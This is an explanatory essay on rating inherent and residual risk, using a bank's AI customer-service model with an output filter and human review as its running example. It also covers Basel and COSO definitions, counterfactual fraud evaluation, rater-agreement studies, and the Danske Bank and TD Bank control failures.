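# Inherent and residual risk in the oversight of AI systems

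## Inherent risk, controls and residual risk

Inherent risk is the level of a risk before accounting for controls, and residual risk is the level that remains after accounting for them. A control is anything an organisation does to make a harm less likely or less severe, such as requiring a second signature on large payments. Banks and auditors have long rated risks both ways, and people who oversee AI systems now encounter the same two ratings or similar ones. Risk managers disagree about whether rating inherent risk is worthwhile.

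Suppose a bank uses an AI model to answer customers' questions. The model explains fees and loan terms, handles disputed card payments and can propose a refund. The bank has put two safeguards (controls on an AI system) in place.

One control is an output filter, a program that checks each reply before the customer sees it and blocks those it classifies as harmful. The filter is often a smaller AI model that scores each reply, and the bank chooses the score at which blocking starts. A stricter setting blocks more harmful replies but also more harmless ones.

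The other safeguard is human review, in which a person checks the model's output or proposed action before it takes effect. In this bank, an employee approves or rejects every refund and reads the replies that the filter marks as doubtful. The employee may have information the filter lacks, such as the customer's earlier complaints, but can read only a limited number of cases in an hour.

The unit that runs the service rates its residual risk "low". An overseer, perhaps a board member or an examiner from the banking supervisor, has to decide how far to rely on that rating. It could mean that the model seldom makes a costly mistake, or that it makes them all day and the filter and the employee catch nearly every one. If the filter were switched off for a week, hardly anyone would notice in the first case, but it would be an emergency in the second.

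The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, which sets global standards for bank regulation, met in Indonesia on 28 and 29 September 2026. Teixeira Alves (2026) reports in *Comité de Basileia reforça vigilância sobre inteligência artificial e risco das criptomoedas* that the Committee noted that AI brings banks new operational risks, including a growing dependence on shared technology and the chance that several institutions run into trouble at the same time. The Committee decided to review whether its categories of operational-risk loss still fit, with particular attention to cybersecurity and AI.

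### The formula

Control effectiveness, written e, is the share of the inherent risk that a control removes. It lies between 0 (the control does nothing) and 1 (the control removes the whole risk). The common formula is then:

residual risk = inherent risk × (1 − e)

If a payments department would make 1,000 faulty payments a year and a control stops 95% of them, e is 0.95 and the residual risk is 1,000 × 0.05, or 50 faulty payments a year.

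The formula works only if both ratings are in the same unit. COSO, a private-sector initiative that publishes frameworks for internal control and risk management, recommends a common unit, preferably the one the organisation uses to measure the objective that the risk affects. The choice of unit can change e substantially. Suppose the 1,000 faulty payments total £1 million, and the 50 that the control misses are worth £5,000 each. The bank still loses £250,000, so a control that stops 95% of the faulty payments removes only 75% of the money at risk.

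Some firms subtract instead of multiplying. Wolters Kluwer's *What is a Risk and Control Self-Assessment (RCSA)?*, a software vendor's guide, gives residual risk as inherent risk minus control effectiveness, and adds that organisations adapt the formula to their own needs. If "effectiveness" means the amount of risk removed, both methods give the same result, since 1,000 − 950 is also 50. If it means a score from one to three, the result has no clear unit.

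### How a bank arrives at the two ratings

Banks often produce both ratings in a risk and control self-assessment (RCSA), in which a business unit rates its own risks and controls. O'Reilly's textbook chapter *Risk and Control Self‐Assessments* describes it as a workshop-style discussion. The scales in the following example come from *Risk and Control Self Assessment*, guidance from the Institute of Operational Risk, a professional body for operational risk managers. The ratings for the customer-service model are invented.

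The unit can list risks by starting from events, such as fraud or a power failure, or by mapping a process and looking for points where it might break. A map of the customer-service model would follow a question from the chat window to the model, then to the filter and the employee, and back to the customer. The resulting list might include the model misstating loan terms to many customers before anyone notices, and the chat window going down for an evening.

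**Rating likelihood and impact before controls.** The unit now rates each risk as if the service had no controls. On the Institute's example scale, likelihood is high if the event would happen more than once a year, medium if at most once every one to five years, and low if at most once every five to ten. Impact is high if the loss would exceed 5% of the organisation's cash flows, medium between 1% and 5%, and low below that. The unit rates the misstated loan terms high for likelihood and medium for impact, which a grid called a risk matrix combines into a single inherent rating of "high". It rates the evening's outage low on both and may well stop there, since the Institute sees little point in assessing the controls on a risk that would hardly matter without them.

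**Rating the controls.** The Institute rates a control "substantial" if it works fully as intended, "adequate" if it has minor flaws, and "requires improvement" if it has significant flaws. The unit rates the filter adequate and the human review substantial. It can base these ratings on managers' judgement or on tests. The Institute advises supporting judgement with loss reports, near misses and audit findings, and strongly recommends also judging whether the controls together are too weak, about right, or more than the risk needs.

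To determine the residual rating, the unit reassesses likelihood and impact with the controls in place. It judges that the two safeguards reduce the likelihood of widespread misstatement from high to low. The impact stays at medium, because an error that gets past both safeguards does as much harm as it would have without them. On this bank's matrix, low likelihood and medium impact give a residual rating of "low".

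The scales are ordinal, so they rank risks without measuring the distance between them. The Institute compares them to a sports league, where the table shows which team is best but not by how much. A bank cannot take 5% of "high", so its staff use the matrix and their own judgement to do roughly what the formula does with numbers. An overseer who sees only the word "low" therefore cannot work out the value of e from it.

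The bank compares the residual rating with the level of risk its board has decided in advance to accept. If that limit is "medium", the customer-service model passes. If the rating were above the limit, the unit would have to strengthen the controls, cut back the service or reduce the risk another way. The Institute reports that organisations most commonly repeat the exercise once a year, and advises extra updates for risks that change faster. An AI model that its supplier replaces every few months seems to belong in that group.

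### What the Basel Committee expects

The Basel Committee's current wording is in *Operational risk* (2026), a chapter dated 1 January 2026 in its new consolidated guidelines. The Committee consulted on a draft in February 2026, explaining in *Consolidated guidelines and sound practices* (2026) that it was compiling and pruning existing guidance and adding no new expectations. The Bank of Japan announced the final version in a notice in November 2026. The Committee first issued its operational-risk principles in 2003, and the draft chapter is based on its *Revisions to the principles for the sound management of operational risk* (2021). None of this has legal force until national authorities write it into their own rules.

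In the draft chapter, the Committee defines inherent risk as "the risk before controls are considered" and residual risk as "the risk exposure after controls are considered". It presents the self-assessment as one of several tools that banks often use, along with records of past losses and scenario analysis. But the Committee says a bank's documents should set out its thresholds or limits for both inherent and residual risk, and how the bank establishes and monitors them. Reports on operational risk should include any breaches.

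A limit on residual risk caps the risk a bank will tolerate when its controls work as assessed. A limit on inherent risk can lead the bank to examine an activity more closely, or reject it, however good the controls appear. In the example, the risk of misstated loan terms is within a residual limit of "medium" but would breach an inherent limit set at the same level. The Committee lets each bank set its own levels.

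The customer-service model would have been rated for both inherent and residual risk before its launch. For any new product or system, the Committee wants the approval process to consider the inherent risks, including legal and model risks, then the necessary controls, the residual risk and whether the bank's limits need to change. The unit that runs the service makes the assessment, and a separate risk function challenges it. The written assessment should be detailed enough for an independent reviewer to see how the bank reached its ratings. The overseer in the example does not yet have that much detail.

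The Committee's definition of operational risk limits what a "low" rating can cover. It defines this risk as the risk of *loss* from failed processes, people or systems or from outside events, including legal risk but not reputational risk. A wrong answer that badly harmed a customer but cost the bank nothing would barely affect the rating, unless the bank chose to count that harm.

Practice has lagged behind the guidance, at least in the past. In the Basel Committee's *Review of the Principles for the Sound Management of Operational Risk* (2014), 60 large banks in 20 jurisdictions rated their own compliance. Identifying and assessing risks was among the four principles they had implemented least thoroughly, and only about two thirds had fully implemented risk and control assessments for new products and initiatives. The figures are now twelve years old. Actual compliance may also have been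 lower than reported, because the Committee did not check the banks' answers on site.

### Where the terms come from

Auditors used the term "inherent risk" before bank supervisors did. They define it as the chance that an account contains a material misstatement before the company's own controls are considered, and they include it in their formula for audit risk. COSO then applied the idea to managing whole companies. Its internal control glossary defines inherent risk as the risk to an organisation's objectives in the absence of "any actions management might take" to change its likelihood or impact. Residual risk is what remains after management has designed and carried out its response.

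COSO's framework for company-wide risk management has a slightly different wording, which NIST's *Inherent Risk*, a glossary entry from the US standards institute, reproduces. It defines inherent risk as the risk without management's "direct or focused" actions. Read literally, the earlier wording excludes everything management does, while this one leaves the ordinary running of the business in place. Both wordings exclude only management's actions, so if the supplier of the bank's AI model trained it to refuse certain requests, the bank's inherent risk arguably includes the effect of that training, because the bank's managers did not do it.

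Not everyone uses these terms in COSO's sense. Risktec's *Inherently Confusing*, an article from a safety consultancy, describes a usage in which "inherent" risk already includes the existing controls and "residual" risk is what would remain after further improvements. An inherent rating of "medium" from a firm that uses the terms this way would correspond to a bank's residual rating. Nuclear engineers avoid the confusion by speaking of "unmitigated" risk. For managers who find a world without controls unrealistic, the O'Reilly chapter suggests defining inherent risk as a risk that could materialise if several controls failed at once. Below, inherent risk always means the level before controls.

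ISO 31000, the International Organization for Standardization's general risk-management standard, omits inherent risk. *Inherent Risk*, an article from the risk-software firm Protecht, notes the omission in the 2009 edition and raises the question of whether it was deliberate. The blog Causal Capital quotes an online forum comment that suggests it was. The commenter recalls that the standard's working group "avoided inherent risk like the plague" and chose to evaluate the existing risk with the existing controls. This is one person's recollection, so it is weak evidence of the group's reasons. Whatever those reasons were, a bank that follows both Basel and ISO 31000 is expected to have a limit on inherent risk under Basel, while ISO 31000 does not use the concept.

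### The two opposed claims

Critics of the inherent rating argue that it describes a state nobody can observe. No bank runs its payments without controls to find out how many would go wrong, so the people in the workshop have to imagine the answer. They conclude that the bank should study only the risk it runs with its existing controls.

Defenders reply that a low residual rating alone does not show how much depends on the controls. The payments department above ends the year with 50 faulty payments, and so does a department that would make only 100 without its control and stops half of them. If each department's control failed for a year, the first would make 1,000 faulty payments and the second 100. Protecht similarly argues that the inherent rating shows which controls are "not negotiable" and where auditors should concentrate their tests.

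The Institute of Operational Risk values the inherent rating as a baseline that shows what the controls contribute, but warns that the rating can be so conceptual that people set it too high or too low. For the customer-service model, a critic of inherent ratings would have the overseer ask for the errors that reached customers last quarter, with the filter and the employee in place. A defender would first want to know how many errors the model made before the filter or the employee caught any.

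## Whether risk without controls can be known

The critics' case that nobody can observe a risk without its controls runs in four steps:

1. A risk rating can guide oversight only if evidence could show it to be wrong.
2. An inherent rating describes a state with no controls.
3. No working organisation is in that state, so no record of losses comes from it.
4. Nothing can therefore correct the inherent rating, and a residual rating derived from it has the same fault.

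The last step matters most to an overseer, because it extends the doubt to the rating that the board compares with its limit.

The FAIR Institute is an association that promotes a method for expressing risk as frequencies and sums of money. Its operational-risk working group objected that an organisation has too many controls built into it for anyone to set them all aside when assessing risk. The group thought this would be difficult even for a new venture.

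The same group complained that a typical inherent rating lumps many different scenarios together. Assessors then rate a set of controls, some of which are irrelevant to some of the scenarios, and combine the two results. Suppose the customer-service unit puts 1,000 expected model errors a year under one heading, of which 900 are misquoted fees and 100 are refunds to people who were owed nothing. The filter catches 95% of the misquoted fees but does not check refunds. If the unit applies 95% to the whole heading, it reports 50 remaining errors, when there are actually 145 (45 misquoted fees and all 100 refunds). The unit can avoid this mistake by rating the two errors separately, so the complaint applies more to careless grouping than to inherent ratings themselves.

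In *Never compare inherent to residual risk again*, on his RISK-ACADEMY blog, Alex Sidorenko argues that most internal auditors compare two expert judgements, each expressed as high, medium or low, and treat the gap as a measurement of the controls. He has seen no evidence that the comparison leads risk managers to any specific decision. Paladin Risk's *The Inherent Risk Fallacy* gives an example of the same mistake. Participants in a workshop consider whether a council official might take bribes over building applications. They rate the risk high without controls and medium with them, and conclude that the controls work. Both ratings were guesses, so the difference between them is a guess too. The article reports that such groups, when asked how they know that a control is effective, tend to answer that nothing has happened, which may only mean that they have been lucky.

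That answer is a poor basis for a residual rating as well.

### Which controls to imagine away

The second step of the argument assumes that "no controls" describes a definite state. Slabotsky, in *Inherent Risk vs. Residual Risk Explained in 90 Seconds*, describes clients who were not comfortable with their current controls until they had an inherent rating to start from. She found that their "inherent" state left out only some of the controls. A state with no controls at all would have no background checks, no job interviews and no locks on any door, and almost any risk would rate high.

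Cody Whelan used to run self-assessments for a financial institution's information-security unit. In the FAIR Institute's *The 3 Problems with RCSA & How to Overcome Them with FAIR*, he applies the definition of inherent risk literally to thieves breaking into a data centre to steal client records. Removing every control eventually means removing the building and leaving the servers in a corn field, and Whelan says he has been in a conversation that went this far.

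Less absurd cases are harder to settle. Suppose an employee of the bank could approve a refund to a friend who is owed nothing. The law against fraud deters some employees, others are too honest to do it, and a password keeps everyone outside the unit away from the refund screen. Under COSO's internal-control definition, an assessor imagines away only what management does, which includes the password but not the law. Honesty presumably stays too, except that the bank may have selected for it with background checks, which are management's doing. Under COSO's other wording, the assessor removes only "direct or focused" actions, so the password might stay as well, since the bank puts passwords on everything. Two careful assessors could therefore give the same refund risk different inherent ratings without either making a mistake.

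The choice of which controls to assume absent also changes how effective the controls appear. Suppose a department has ten losses a year and would have 1,000 without its payment checks, so its control effectiveness is 99%. If the assessor also assumes there is no staff training and estimates 3,000 losses, effectiveness rises to 99.7%, although nothing in the department has changed. An overseer who compares two departments needs to know that both estimates assume the same controls are absent.

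The critics are right that the usual definition is vague, but a bank can fix this by naming the controls it assumes are switched off. For example, it could estimate how many wrong answers would reach customers if the filter and the employee's review stopped and everything else continued. The situation is still hypothetical, but its limits are defined. Some critics come close to this position. The FAIR Institute's working group mentions a suggestion from Jack Jones, who created the FAIR method, to redefine inherent risk as the risk that exists when key controls fail.

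*R-BED* (2026), a framework for evaluating AI systems, takes a related approach by defining inherent risk as the potential consequences of a system under its intended authority and exposure, with controls "not yet credited". An assessor who uses this definition does not count on the controls until there is evidence that they work, but does not have to imagine that they were never built.

Jones later offered a way to quantify risk under the stricter definition. Slabotsky reports that Jones uses the example of ransomware, malicious software that locks a firm's data until the firm pays. The analyst sets the probability of an attack in the next year at 100% and the loss at the full value of the business, or at the sum of the worst losses of each type. Any two analysts could reproduce that figure, but nearly every firm would get the maximum rating, whether or not it could restore its data from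 backups within a day.

Carl Gibson's *The nonsense of inherent risk* (2023) makes a different objection, which Walter Ehrlich, a South African risk consultant, reports and extends in *Inherent Risk - Are we perpetuating nonsense?*. Gibson calls inherent risk "confected nonsense" and complains that methods encourage people to imagine likelihood and consequence without controls. He limits his objection to risk management and does not extend it to auditing. Ehrlich adds that "inherent" means permanent and inseparable, as the tendency to explode is in dynamite. Careful storage affects where and when dynamite explodes but does not remove that tendency. On this view, a risk that controls can reduce was never inherent, and COSO's definition is "simply wrong". Ehrlich also suspects that executives like having inherent and residual ratings because the drop from one to the other earns them undeserved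 praise.

The point about language may well be correct, but it does not change the evidence. Ehrlich proposes to call the level of risk with all controls removed "gross risk" and to keep using it for screening. Elsewhere in the same article, he defines gross risk as the level that assumes the *main* controls have failed. His proposal keeps the disputed rating under another name and does not settle which controls to remove.

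### Ten losses a year

Suppose the bank has decided which controls to switch off. Its records show ten losses a year with those controls working. The formula then gives 10 = inherent risk × (1 − e), which is one equation with two unknowns. Any inherent figure above ten will fit if the bank picks the matching value of e. Statisticians call this an identification problem. The bank cannot tell which pair of values is right, however many years of the same data it collects. The table gives three possible pairs, and its last column shows the losses the bank should expect if the controls stopped for one week.

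| Losses a year without controls | Control effectiveness | Losses a year with controls | Losses in one week without controls |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 99% | 10 | 19 |
| 100 | 90% | 10 | 2 |
| 20 | 50% | 10 | 0.4 |

British card fraud shows how stable losses can hide a growing underlying risk. According to UK Finance's *Annual Fraud Report 2026* (2026), criminals took £592.5 million through unauthorised card fraud in 2024 and £594.9 million in 2025. Over the same period, the amount of fraud the industry prevented rose from £1,190.6 million to £1,333.3 million. Together the figures imply that attempted fraud grew by about 8%, while controls improved just enough to hold losses almost level.

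The critics' fourth step looks weak for losses as common as these. A bank that has ten losses a year can count them, so it can rate residual risk without first rating inherent risk. The Institute of Operational Risk considers the residual rating the easier of the two because actual experience and past losses can support it. Some large banks may already have worked this way in 2014. In its review that year, the Basel Committee found that some of the 60 banks used inherent risk, control assessment and residual risk in their self-assessments, while others did not use all three. By "some" the Committee typically meant more than ten banks and fewer than 20. Its summary does not identify which concept each bank left out, and the finding may not describe current practice.

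When a bank does derive the residual figure from the inherent one, a small error in control effectiveness can change the result more than a large error in the inherent estimate. An inherent estimate of 1,000 losses and 99% effectiveness give a residual of 10. If the inherent figure should have been 2,000, the residual is 20. If effectiveness is really 97%, the residual is 30.

The residual depends on the share of losses the control misses, so a fall in effectiveness from 99% to 97% triples the residual by raising that share from 1% to 3%. With a weak control, an error in the inherent estimate can matter more. At 50% effectiveness, 1,000 inherent losses leave 500. A two-point fall in effectiveness raises that to 520, whereas doubling the inherent figure raises it to 1,000. Critics who concentrate on the inherent estimate are therefore addressing the larger source of error mainly where controls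 are poor. Where a unit claims that its controls are excellent, an overseer should worry more about that claim than about the inherent estimate.

Such a claim is also hard to check. Suppose the bank tests a control with 100 deliberately faulty payments. A control that is 99% effective will miss one on average, and one that is 97% effective will miss three. But about one time in five, the 97% control will miss one or none, and the bank could easily mistake it for the 99% control.

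### Evidence from working organisations

Defenders of the inherent rating reply to the third step that people routinely estimate counterfactuals. The bank has never run a year without controls, but it may have information about the attempts its controls stop, the days when the controls fail, and what happens at firms without them.

Causal Capital (2012) argues that a risk analyst can often calculate inherent risk without asking staff "to imagine the entire world of controls blowing-up". In its example, a control that works half the time filters out two fraudulent sales, so there must have been four. An analyst who knows the total number of sales and the number of good ones can subtract to find the number of fraudulent ones. A reader objected in the comments that anyone who already knows how effective the control is doesn't need the inherent figure. Another difficulty is that the analyst can't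 calculate the 50% from the number of sales blocked and has to learn it some other way.

Payment fraud avoids part of that difficulty because victims see the missed frauds on their bank statements and complain, so the industry has a reasonable count of both the frauds it stopped and those it missed. UK Finance reports that in 2025 its members prevented £1.68 billion of unauthorised fraud and lost £703.4 million. That puts the attempted total at about £2.38 billion and e at about 0.70. For cheques alone, with £107.4 million prevented and £4.1 million lost, e is about 0.96.

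These figures still do not describe a world without controls. The total may include genuine payments that a bank blocked, and it may count the same money three times if a thief tries one stolen card at three shops. It also misses fraud that nobody attempts because the control is there. For example, UK Finance credits chip cards with the long fall in counterfeit-card fraud, which cost £36.9 million in 2016 and £4.7 million in 2025. Criminals who gave up making fake cards for use in Britain do not appear under "prevented". Criminals still use such cards in countries that have not adopted chip and PIN, so fraud there gives a partial view of what the control prevents.

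Criminals also change what they attempt. One-time passcodes made online card fraud harder, so fraudsters began tricking customers into reading the codes out. Between 2016 and 2025, the average loss per fraudulent remote card purchase fell from £300 to £132, while the number of cases more than doubled to 3.2 million. If banks abolished passcodes tomorrow, they would face criminals whose methods have changed since 2016. *R-BED* argues that the probability of an attempt to misuse an AI system generally changes with the system and its controls, so a test result holds only for the effort and system version tested.

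Some firms go further and deliberately create the missing evidence. Manapat's *Counterfactual Evaluation of Machine Learning Models* describes how the payments company Stripe did this with a model that scores each payment for fraud. Stripe blocked payments that scored above 50, so it never learned which of them would have been fraudulent. It then let a small random share of those payments through and waited to see which ones cardholders complained about.

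Manapat illustrates the calculation with invented numbers. Of one million payments, 900,000 score below 50 and go through, and 10,000 of these are fraudulent. The other 100,000 score above 50. The company releases 5% of them, or 5,000, and 4,000 of those are fraudulent. Each released payment represents 20 high-scoring ones, so the estimate is 80,000 frauds among the high-scoring payments and 90,000 overall. The model's effectiveness is the share of fraud that scores above 50, which is 80,000 out of 90,000, or 89%. The trial also shows that a fifth of the payments the model would have blocked were legitimate, which the company could not learn by counting blocked payments.

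This is the best reply to the claim that nobody can observe the uncontrolled state, because Stripe does observe a random sample of it. To get that sample, the company in the example lets through 4,000 frauds it would have stopped, on top of the 10,000 it would have missed anyway. To save money, Stripe releases many payments that score just over 50 and very few that score near 100. But a fraud that had a 1-in-100 chance of release counts as 100 frauds in the estimate, so releasing a few more or fewer of these by chance can change the total a lot. The method also removes only the blocking, not the fraudsters' expectation of being blocked, and more of them might have tried without that expectation.

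Controls sometimes fail by accident, which gives the bank a similar sample. The last column of the table shows how much the bank can learn from it. After one week without the controls, about 19 losses would support the first explanation, and no losses would nearly rule it out. The bank should treat the result with some caution, because staff who know that a control is down may take more care, and an attacker who knows it may try harder. Even so, the bank can learn more about inherent risk from one such week than from years of ordinary loss records.

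Near misses give weaker but more frequent evidence. If the filter passes a wrong answer and the employee catches it, the bank has seen the filter fail without harm to the customer. With enough of these cases, the bank could estimate how often only the employee keeps an error from reaching a customer. Banks have to record near misses first, and the Basel Committee found that in 2014 fewer than about ten of the 60 banks collected and analysed all their operational-risk events, including near misses. One bank used its loss data to check whether its self-assessments had rated a risk or control wrongly. Critics say this kind of correction cannot happen, although recorded losses provide only an indirect test of the inherent rating.

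Other firms' losses provide more evidence. Many of the banks in the 2014 review belonged to consortia that pool loss data, and some used the data in their self-assessments. Those firms have controls too, so their average loss reflects residual risk. The pooled data is more useful when it includes losses at firms that lacked a particular control and identifies the missing control.

A newly launched activity can have fewer controls than a mature one, so its first months may show how much the later controls reduce risk. But the Basel Committee expects banks to consider controls before launch, so a compliant bank never operates the activity without controls. Customers may also use a new service differently from an old one, which makes the two periods harder to compare. Banks also often missed this evidence. In 2014, more than 20 of the banks lacked either a full process for monitoring risks after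 they approved a new initiative or a formal review once it was running.

### Rare and severe events

The replies work well for card fraud and faulty payments, which happen every day, but much less well for the event that boards fear most. Such an event might happen once in ten years without controls, and once in a century with controls that stop nine cases in ten.

If the controls were down for a week, the event would have about a 1-in-500 chance of happening, so the bank would learn almost nothing from a week without it. Nobody would let through a random 5% of potential catastrophes to measure the risk. The ordinary loss record is hardly more informative. Ten years without the event are 90% likely if the controls work as described and still 35% likely if they do nothing, so the workshop participants who said "nothing has happened" could have had useless controls.

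Rare events are a problem for critics of the inherent rating as well as for its defenders. The critics require that evidence be able to correct a rating, but a bank that assesses only its current risk still has no record of losses from a once-in-a-century event with which to correct its residual rating. For such events, the critics' argument shows that both ratings rest on judgement, and it gives no reason to trust the residual one more.

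Pooling data across banks helps somewhat. Sixty banks observed for ten years provide 600 bank-years of data, in which an event that happens once a century at each bank should occur about six times. Six cases are too few to estimate its frequency precisely, but an investigator can examine which controls were absent and which failed in each one. Near misses help if several things must go wrong to cause the event and the bank often sees the first of them. To estimate the likelihood of the full event from near misses, the bank has to predict how the remaining controls would behave, usually by assuming that they fail independently.

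The size of a loss is often easier to establish than its likelihood. Sidorenko traces inherent risk to the insurers' "maximum possible loss", the most a catastrophe could destroy with no controls in place. He notes that underwriters later moved to an estimate that takes likelihood into account, and infers that even the original users found the older figure exaggerated. But an underwriter could check the older figure against the value of the building. A bank can make a similar check on its customer-service model. If the model could issue refunds of up to £500 without review, and handles 2,000 requests a day, the most the bank could lose in a day is £1 million. A strict assessor might call the £500 limit a control. *R-BED* would presumably treat it as part of the system's intended authority, and its inherent rating concerns consequences of this kind rather than how often they would occur. An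 overseer can therefore ask for evidence about impact even where likelihood without controls is guesswork.

### Whether assessors agree

When a risk rating rests only on judgement, it matters whether two assessors would give the same rating. Sidorenko and Whelan both say that assessors do not, because one person calls "likely" what another calls "moderately likely". Whelan suggests tying each word to a frequency and a sum of money as a first step. The closest experiments concern computer security and AI harms, and assessors in bank workshops may do better or worse.

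Wunder, Kurtz and colleagues (2023), in *Shedding Light on CVSS Scoring Inconsistencies*, surveyed 196 people who use the Common Vulnerability Scoring System at work. The system's base score rates the severity of a software flaw without considering a particular user's environment, so it roughly resembles an inherent risk rating. The participants disagreed on several parts of the score, even for very common types of flaw. Nine months later, 59 of them scored the same flaws again, and 68% of those gave different severity ratings. The researchers attributed the inconsistency more to unclear parts of the scoring system than to the raters' experience. About 85% of the evaluators considered the system inconsistent, but most participants still found it useful.

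Raters agreed less when the questions were looser. In *Farsight* (2024), a study of a tool that helps people foresee harms from AI applications, seven raters judged 895 possible harms, with three raters for each. They rated on a four-point scale how far they agreed that the harm was likely and that it was severe. The average kappa, a measure of agreement that is 0 when raters agree no more than by chance and 1 when they agree perfectly, was 0.14 for likelihood and 0.09 for severity.

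A detailed scoring guide seems to make ratings much more consistent. In *Beyond the Mandate* (2026), a security analysis of a protocol that lets AI agents make payments, eight people rated threats that one rater had already scored. They answered 21 narrow questions about each threat instead of choosing a severity band, and the researchers worked out the band from the answers. The result matched the original band in 111 of 120 ratings, or 92.5%. That percentage probably overstates how well the method works, because bands are coarse and raters agree easily if most threats fall into the same one. People who follow the same guide can also reach the same wrong answer. But the result is evidence against the view that ratings made without loss data must be arbitrary.

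Rating controls has its own difficulties, even though an assessor can inspect them. In *A Deterministic and Auditable AI Security Risk Assessment Framework* (2026), two assessors scored the strength of 30 controls from 0 to 3. Their scores matched for 60% of the controls and were within one level for 96.7%. They disagreed mostly when a control was documented but they found no evidence that it was running, such as a security scan that the written procedure mentioned but the software did not enforce. In doubtful cases, the study used the lower score.

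## Whether separate ratings stop controls getting too much credit

A bank over-credits a control when it assumes the control removes more risk than it does. Defenders of the inherent rating can accept that it is often a rough estimate, since nobody runs a bank without controls. They can still argue that it makes over-crediting less likely, because even a rough figure helps an overseer see where a mistake about a control would do a lot of damage.

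Their argument starts from arithmetic. Two of the pairs of figures that fit ten losses a year could describe two real activities in one bank. Without controls, activity A would have 20 losses a year and activity B would have 1,000. With controls, both have ten. A's control normally stops ten losses a year, so a one-month failure would add about 0.8 losses. B's control normally stops 990, so the same failure would add about 82.5.

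| | Activity A | Activity B |
|---|---|---|
| Losses a year without the control | 20 | 1,000 |
| Control effectiveness | 50% | 99% |
| Losses a year with the control | 10 | 10 |
| Extra losses if the control fails for one month | 0.8 | 82.5 |
| Extra losses a year if effectiveness is really nine points lower | 1.8 | 90 |

The inherent figures need not be exact for this to hold. If B would really have 500 losses a year without its control, a month-long failure would cause about 41 extra losses, still about 49 times as many as A's.

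The second premise is that an overseer who sees only the residual rating cannot tell A from B. That is true of any report that gives each activity a single figure or word. Adding the inherent rating would distinguish A from B, but so would adding the number of losses each control stopped last year. The premise therefore supports reporting a second figure, but not the inherent rating in particular.

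An overseer who has few testers and sees only two equal residual ratings has no reason to test B's control first, so the control that prevents the most loss may go untested. The overseer may even start with A's control, which looks weaker because it misses half the losses. These predictions about behaviour are plausible, but they do not follow from the arithmetic. Neither does the last premise, that an overseer who sees the inherent rating will have B's control tested and act on the result.

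### What a bank does with the inherent rating

The rating helps a bank decide which controls to test first and how often. If the bank tests B's control once a year, a failure just after one test could let through almost 990 extra losses before the next test. Monthly tests would cut that to about 82. If A's control failed for a whole year, it would let through only ten extra losses.

In practice, someone would probably notice 82 extra faulty payments in a month even without a test. Money laundering is different, because a bank that handles criminals' money seldom loses any of its own. A failed money-laundering control can go unnoticed until someone tests it or the police contact the bank, so the defenders' argument matters most for harms of this kind. Some wrong answers from the customer-service model would also go unnoticed, if customers believed them and never complained.

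The bank must also decide who tests the controls. The Basel Committee expects three lines of defence: the business unit, a separate risk function, and independent assurance such as internal audit. It expects the testing to suit the different risks and key controls, but leaves the details to each bank. A bank might let A's unit test its own control and have internal auditors test B's.

A bank can tie approval levels to the inherent rating in the same way. It might let the head of a unit approve A but send B to a board committee, even though both have the same residual rating. Whoever approves B accepts ten losses a year and a heavy dependence on one control, which may be too large a decision for the unit that profits from the activity.

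### How supervisors keep the two assessments apart

Some supervisors already rate risk and controls separately. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) supervises US national banks. Under its handbook *Bank Supervision Process*, examiners rate the quantity of each type of risk as low, moderate or high, and the quality of risk management as strong, satisfactory, insufficient or weak. The OCC wants them to assess the two independently, without letting good management lower the quantity rating, and then weigh them together in an aggregate rating. An overseer who sees an aggregate of "moderate" can check the separate ratings to see whether it came from high risk under strong management or moderate risk under satisfactory management.

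The Toronto Centre's *Drivers of External and Inherent Risks in Risk-Based Supervision* (2022), guidance for financial supervisors, calls the separation "paramount". In its example, a supervisor finds that the risk of a firm's savings customers losing money through poor information or unsuitable advice has risen over twelve months, although the product is the same. The risk is also higher than at another firm with a similar product. Neither difference is due to controls. A supervisor who rated only the net risk would see it rise but could not tell whether the firm's customers or its controls had changed.

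The quantity of risk and the quality of its management are harder to rate separately for operational risk, such as fraud or the AI model's mistakes. The OCC accepts that internal controls heavily influence both. It also treats numerous control deficiencies as a possible sign of excessive operational risk. An examiner who follows this advice may let good controls lower the quantity rating and then credit the same controls again in the management rating.

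The OCC probably has little choice. For a loan, an examiner can start from the amount lent, which doesn't depend on the bank's controls. Fraud and human error have no such starting figure, so the examiner again has to decide which controls to assume are absent.

### Money-laundering controls that did not work

Denmark's Danske Bank acquired an Estonian business whose customers included many from Russia and other former Soviet states. According to the *Danske Report*, a law firm's investigation for the bank, head office believed for a long time that suitable anti-money-laundering procedures mitigated the high risk these customers posed. But the Estonian branch had its own IT platform, outside the group's transaction monitoring, and many of its documents were in Estonian or Russian. Head office learned that its belief was wrong in early 2014, from a whistleblower's report and letters from its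 internal auditors.

Head office had evidently judged the customers to be high risk before it took the procedures into account, so in effect it had a correct inherent rating, whether or not anyone recorded it. Its mistake was to give the controls too much credit, and knowing that the risk was high did not lead it to check them in time.

The Danish FSA, Denmark's financial supervisor, reports that it too received an early warning, in 2007, when Russia's central bank raised concerns about some Russian customers of Danske Bank's Estonian unit. The Danish FSA asked the bank for a report and discussed the matter with its head of legal, so it was questioning the organisation whose controls were in doubt.

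Finantsinspektsioon, the Estonian supervisor responsible for money-laundering supervision there, inspected Danske Bank's Estonian branch in 2007, 2009 and 2014, according to *Jesper Berg's speaking notes from the Folketing's hearing on Danske Bank*, which the Danish FSA published after a parliamentary hearing in 2018. Only the last inspection, which produced a very critical report, led to the closure of the high-risk business. Finantsinspektsioon followed it in 2015 with an order to repair the branch's risk controls. The high-risk business had continued after the first two inspections, so an outside inspection does not guarantee that anyone will discover a failed control or shut down the activity that depends on it.

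The *Consent Order Imposing Civil Money Penalty* (2024) from FinCEN, the US Treasury's financial-crime bureau, covers TD Bank in the United States from 2012 to May 2024. FinCEN found that the officer responsible for compliance knew about material gaps in transaction monitoring that lasted for many years. For example, the bank did not monitor cheques. Between 2018 and 2023 it processed more than 3,000 transactions, worth over $300 million, for a fraudulent investment scheme, and nearly half of them involved cheques. It began reporting the scheme only after law enforcement asked about it in 2021, and its reports then covered about 1% of the suspicious activity.

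*Landmark Bank Secrecy Act Resolution Signals Increasing Focus* (2024), a note by the law firm Latham & Watkins, quotes a finding that one well-known gap in TD's monitoring had let trillions of dollars a year pass unmonitored since at least 2008. TD neither admitted nor denied FinCEN's findings, apart from the facts in its plea agreements.

In its own order, the OCC listed the bank's risk assessments and independent testing among the deficiencies. If TD did rate inherent risk separately, doing so did not lead it to close the gap. FinCEN describes incentives against closing it. In their annual self-assessments, two senior anti-money-laundering managers listed developing the programme on a flat budget "without compromising risk appetite" as an accomplishment. Better information about where the bank depended on its controls would have been of limited use to managers who took credit for holding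 down spending on them.

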